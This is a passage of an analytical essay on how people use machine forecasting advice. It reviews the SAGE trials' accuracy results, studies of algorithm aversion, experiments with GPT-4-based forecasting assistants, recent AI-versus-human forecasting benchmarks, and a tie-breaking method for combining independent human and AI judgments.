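SAGE's main comparison had no human adviser, so it cannot show whether people discounted the machine because it was a machine. *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) addressed this with two studies funded by the same IARPA grant as SAGE. The researchers recorded people's forecasts of geopolitical events before offering them advice, so they didn't need to estimate these initial forecasts from another group's.

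People said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics. In the second study, they preferred a hybrid of the two on both subjects. These preferences did not affect how persuasive they found the advice. That depended on how the advice compared with their own forecast, including how far apart the two were and how confident the adviser was relative to them. The role of confidence makes it more plausible that SAGE's confirming forecasts were influential partly because they were more confident than the prior.

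In other settings, the label does affect how much people rely on advice. Logg and colleagues gave lay people identical advice on how heavy a person in a photograph was. Participants gave the advice a weight of 45% when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people. This is the opposite of algorithm aversion, so a general dislike of machines is a poor explanation for the low average weight in SAGE.

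*Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice* (Himmelstein, 2022) summarizes three studies of geopolitical and other forecasts. People who received advice revised their forecasts only about half the time, whatever the source of the advice, although it would have improved their accuracy on average. If half of SAGE's forecasters also ignored the machine, the other half must have moved an average of 28% of the way towards its forecast to produce the overall average of 14%.

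*The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) reports two experiments in which people had to choose an adviser before deciding whether to revise a geopolitical forecast. They tended to choose hybrid advisers when they could, but revised no differently after hearing from them, and the option of hybrid advice did not make them more accurate. Himmelstein had predicted that offering hybrid advice would lead people to revise more often and become more accurate.

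Charging for advice had a clearer effect. People asked for it more selectively and gained more accuracy when they did ask. This may be partly because people who must pay ask mainly when they expect to benefit. Larger gains per request also need not mean larger gains overall. On SAGE, the machine's forecast was free and already on the screen, so forecasters never had to decide whether they needed help with a question.

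## Whether seeing machine forecasts made people more accurate

Abeliuk and colleagues only simulated the machine's effect on accuracy, but both trials also produced real scores for people who saw its forecasts and people who did not.

### The first trial

In the first trial, volunteers who saw the machine's forecast did worse than those who did not. Beger and Ward give these average Brier scores, where lower is better:

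| Volunteers | Questions with a machine forecast | Questions with no historical data |
|---|---|---|
| No-chart group | 0.28 (274 forecasts) | 0.31 (510) |
| Chart-only group | 0.23 (973) | 0.26 (1,702) |
| Machine-forecast group | 0.32 (1,119) | 0.38 (3,090) |

The machine itself scored 0.39. The chart-only group and the machine-forecast group probably differed in skill from the start. On questions with no data, where nobody saw a chart or a forecast, the chart-only group was ahead by 0.12, compared with 0.09 in the middle column. That difference in skill may partly explain why, in the middle column, charts appear to have helped people and the machine's forecasts appear to have more than cancelled the benefit.

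The gap is also too large for the machine to have caused it if people gave its forecasts a weight of only 14%. When someone averages two forecasts, the Brier score of the result is never worse than the same average of the two scores. People who would have scored 0.23 alone, and who gave 14% weight to a machine that scored 0.39, should have scored 0.25 at worst. To end up at 0.32 they would have needed to give it at least 56%. (This assumes that the machine was about as accurate when they consulted it as it was in general, and that they did not follow it mainly when it was wrong.)

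Beger and Ward concluded that it was unclear why the chart-only group did so well. Another explanation they considered was that seeing charts reminds people to think about past values, even on questions without a chart. But the machine-forecast group also saw charts, and it did worse than the no-chart group on questions with no data. Chart-only volunteers who had made few forecasts also did as well on these questions as the most active ones. One chart about Iraqi oil production used the wrong data and pointed to the wrong answer, yet the chart-only volunteers who saw it scored 0.07, against 0.45 for those who also saw a machine forecast. These scores come from only 5 and 21 forecasts.

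Beger and Ward looked separately at ten questions on which the machine beat every group of people. The people who saw the machine's forecasts still did worse on these than the other volunteers. Chance could explain this, because only 20 chart-only volunteers and 40 from the machine-forecast group had answered any of the ten, and a few accurate and very active people can change the average in groups that small. The gap would also be expected if the people who saw the forecasts were less skilled and moved only a little towards them.

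The paid Mechanical Turk workers allow a cleaner comparison, although they joined almost two months late and none were in the chart-only group. Their no-chart and machine-forecast groups both scored 0.45 on questions with no data, so the two groups seem to have been equally skilled. On questions with a machine forecast, the no-chart group scored 0.39 and the machine-forecast group scored 0.38, so seeing a chart and a forecast together made almost no difference. Software faults made some of those charts and forecasts wrong, and a working system might have helped more.

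Beger and Ward also ran a regression and found that seeing a chart helped slightly and seeing a machine forecast hurt slightly. The regression had no term for a person's group, so if people in the machine-forecast group were less skilled, it would attribute their lower accuracy to the forecasts. Everything Beger and Ward measured about the forecasters and what they saw explained only about 1% of the variation in scores.

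### What a skill gap would do to the estimated weights

If the chart-only group was more skilled, its forecasts are a poor estimate of what the machine-forecast group would have predicted alone. Suppose the chart-only group gives the correct option a 60% probability, while the machine-forecast group would have given it 50% without help and actually puts 14% weight on the machine forecast.

| Machine's probability for the correct option | What the machine-forecast group enters | Apparent weight on the machine |
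|---|---|---|
| 30% | 47.2% | 43% |
| 80% | 54.2% | −29% |

People seem to follow the machine closely when it is wrong and move away when it is right. The first trial's machine was much less accurate than the chart-only group, so the first kind of error was probably more common, and the true average weight may have been below 14%. Abeliuk and colleagues' separate priors for the two skill levels should remove only part of this bias.

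The same bias makes it more credible that skilled forecasters gave more weight to helpful machine forecasts. If the group that saw machine forecasts was less skilled, that would have produced the opposite pattern, so the real tendency may have been stronger than the estimate.

All of this assumes that the two papers describe the same people. They probably overlap heavily, but the samples may not coincide.

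### The second trial

For the second trial, Benjamin and colleagues rescaled the scores on each question to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that hard questions would not dominate the results. Lower scores are still better.

| Group | Mean | Median | 25th percentile | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chart | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 | 0.958 |
| Chart only | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 | 0.987 |
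| Machine forecast | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 | 1.143 |
| Adjustable model | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 | 0.989 |

The chart-only and machine-forecast groups used the same website, and their means differ by about a hundredth of a standard deviation. The no-chart group has the best mean and median, but it used a different site. These figures cover all 398 questions, more than half of which had no machine forecast, which dilutes any effect of seeing one.

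Benjamin and colleagues conclude that machine forecasts helped skilled forecasters but not average ones. On questions with charts, skilled forecasters who saw the machine's predictions scored −0.618, against −0.545 for skilled forecasters in the no-chart group. This difference of 0.073 standard deviations could come from the forecasts, the charts or the different website.

The definition of skill is another problem. Benjamin and colleagues seem to identify skilled forecasting by the 25th percentile of each group's own scores, whereas the 2020 paper used accuracy on separate questions. The machine-forecast group had the most spread-out scores, and a group with more spread will usually have a better 25th percentile even if its members are no more skilled at using the machine. The result adds only modest support to the 2020 finding that better forecasters made better use of the machine.

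Pooled forecasts improved more than individual ones. Benjamin and colleagues found that the combined forecasts of people who had seen the machine's predictions had a 6% better Brier score than those of people who had not. Pooling may have increased the gain because the method gave more weight to people with good track records, who may have improved the most. Adding the machine's forecasts to the pool improved the score by a further 2 to 3%. None of these gains was statistically significant on its own.

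### Where the whole system's advantage came from

SAGE's best official method scored 0.3065 over all the questions, against 0.3398 for the best method using only the no-chart group, an improvement of about 10%. Benjamin and colleagues reran the forecasts to find out where the difference of 0.0333 came from:

| What they combined | Advantage over the no-chart group's best method | Share of the total |
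|---|---|---|
| No-chart group's forecasts, pooled by SAGE's method | 0.010 | 31% |
| The same, plus the forecasts of SAGE's own users | 0.032 | 97% |
| The same, plus the machine models | 0.033 | 100% |

Almost all of the advantage came from human forecasts and the way SAGE pooled them. About two thirds of it appeared when SAGE's own users joined the pool. Some of these users had seen machine forecasts, but adding them also increased the crowd from 538 people to 1,085. The analysis does not separate the benefit of a larger crowd from that of showing people machine forecasts.

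Benjamin told USC Viterbi in 2021 that adding statistical models "did improve accuracy", referring to the forecasting system as a whole rather than its typical user.

Including the machine in the pool helped more when there were few people. SAGE's best method counted a machine forecast as equal to eight average forecasters on questions with a historical series. In a simulation, Benjamin and colleagues removed more and more people from the pool, and accuracy fell less when the pool included the machine. That would matter to an agency with more questions than its forecasters can cover.

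### Attempts to help people use the machine

People in the adjustable-model group rarely used their controls. The group was the most accurate of the three SAGE groups on average, but it did not do well on questions with charts, the only ones where the controls could have helped. The controls therefore probably did not cause its better average.

Training worked better. The team randomly assigned people either to take the half-hour course, presented as a cartoon story, or to read popular articles about forecasting with no practical tips. Afterwards, the trained people were more accurate by 0.56 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, the average trained forecaster would have beaten about 71% of untrained ones. The team also checked that the trained group had not been better before the course.

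But the course taught probability as well as how to use the models, so people may simply have become better at forecasting. Benjamin and colleagues do not report whether the course changed how much weight people gave to machine forecasts. A larger benefit on questions with a machine forecast, or among people who could see one, would have suggested that it did.

SAGE never tested Abeliuk and colleagues' proposal to tell forecasters how well the machine was likely to do on each question, and the second trial suggests that doing so would have been difficult. Benjamin and colleagues looked for features of the questions and data that predicted whether the machine or the people would do better, and found no clear pattern. Late in the trial, a more complex model became slightly informative. Given one machine forecast that beat the pooled human forecast and one that did not, it would have ranked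 them correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the same measure, it was somewhat better, at 69%, at identifying machine forecasts that were clearly worse than spreading the probability evenly across the possible answers. The team might therefore have been able to warn forecasters when a machine forecast was likely to be bad, but the trial ended before they could try.

### Advice from language models

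Unlike ARIMA, which could only show people a number and a chart, a language model can discuss the question, explain its reasoning and respond to objections. In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people to forecast six quantities, including the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea and the exchange rate between the dollar and the Russian rouble (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024).

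Some people received an assistant based on GPT-4-Turbo, which was one of OpenAI's best models at the time. The assistant was told to follow the habits of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Others received an assistant based on the same model that was told to be overconfident and to ignore base rates (how often similar things had happened before). The control group had a weaker model that was told not to make forecasts.

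Both groups that used GPT-4-Turbo forecast more accurately than the control group. Average error was 24% lower with the good assistant and 28% lower with the overconfident one, although the overconfident assistant's own forecasts were worse on all six questions. When asked directly, it overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, compared with 20% for the good assistant.

Much of this odd result comes from one question about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the computing power behind the currency. Many people seem to have confused it with Bitcoin's price, and those with the overconfident assistant made this mistake at most half as often. Without that question, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues had not planned this second analysis, so it is weaker evidence about which assistant was better, but both analyses found that even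 the overconfident one helped.

They suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with the model may itself improve people's forecasts. The format may also have mattered, because people could enter any number, and some forecasts were wrong by several orders of magnitude. Even a poor assistant can help someone work out whether the answer is in the thousands or the millions. SAGE's answer options already gave people a rough idea of the scale, so its machine forecasts had fewer such errors to prevent.

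Unlike in SAGE, skilled and unskilled forecasters gained about equally. This is not strong evidence against the SAGE finding, because the experiment measured skill with just three short questions. Everyone in the experiment had some kind of chatbot, so the results do not show how people with GPT-4-Turbo would have compared with people working alone.

### How good the adviser is now

AI systems have since become much better forecasters. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of its ten best bots with ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points. If the bots give the correct answer to a yes-or-no question a 50% chance, a 20-point lead means the professionals give it about 61%, and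 a 0.26-point lead means they give it 50.1%. Four of the professionals still individually beat every bot.

Results from ForecastBench, a public benchmark, suggest the same. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer AI forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Metaculus avoids the problem by asking people and bots the same new questions.

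Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and entrants see the market's current price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price on these questions, and that 442 had done worse than they would have by copying it.

Most people who consult an AI are not superforecasters, and AI systems overtook the general public earlier. By October 2025, the public's median forecast had fallen from second to 22nd place on ForecastBench in a year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* SAGE's volunteers had reason to be cautious, because the machine was less accurate than they were. But if an adviser is more accurate than the person, the formula for combining unbiased forecasts gives the adviser's forecast more than half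 the weight, and moving only 14% of the way towards it would lose most of the benefit.

### Combining independent judgments instead

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose a method that keeps the AI's answer hidden from people. A person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

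Researchers tested this method on ten existing data sets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. For each case, they calculated the method's result for every possible pair of people who had judged that case without AI help. In all ten data sets, the method was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

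The gain came from cases where the first person and the AI disagreed, about a third of the total. When the AI was right, people who saw its advice switched to its answer 34% of the time, while the independent second person agreed with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer 47% of the time. The tie-breaking method was more accurate overall because the AI was more often right than wrong in these disagreements.

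The tie-breaking method takes more labour because it needs a second person in 22 to 49% of cases, depending on the data set. Some of its advantage may therefore come from consulting another person rather than from hiding the AI's answer. It also works less well when the AI is much more accurate than the people. In a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone only 51%, little better than guessing. Some groups that saw the AI's answer with an explanation beat the tie-breaking method on this task, because the second person was too unreliable to settle disagreements.

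None of the ten data sets involved geopolitical forecasting, and in all of them people chose between two answers. Probability forecasts don't need a tie-breaker, because a system can average the human and machine forecasts using whatever weights have worked best in the past. SAGE did this, but many of the people in its pool had already seen a machine forecast, so the pool could count the machine forecast twice. Comparing SAGE's approach with one that kept the two sources separate would require the same people, questions and pooling method for both, and Benjamin and colleagues report no such test.
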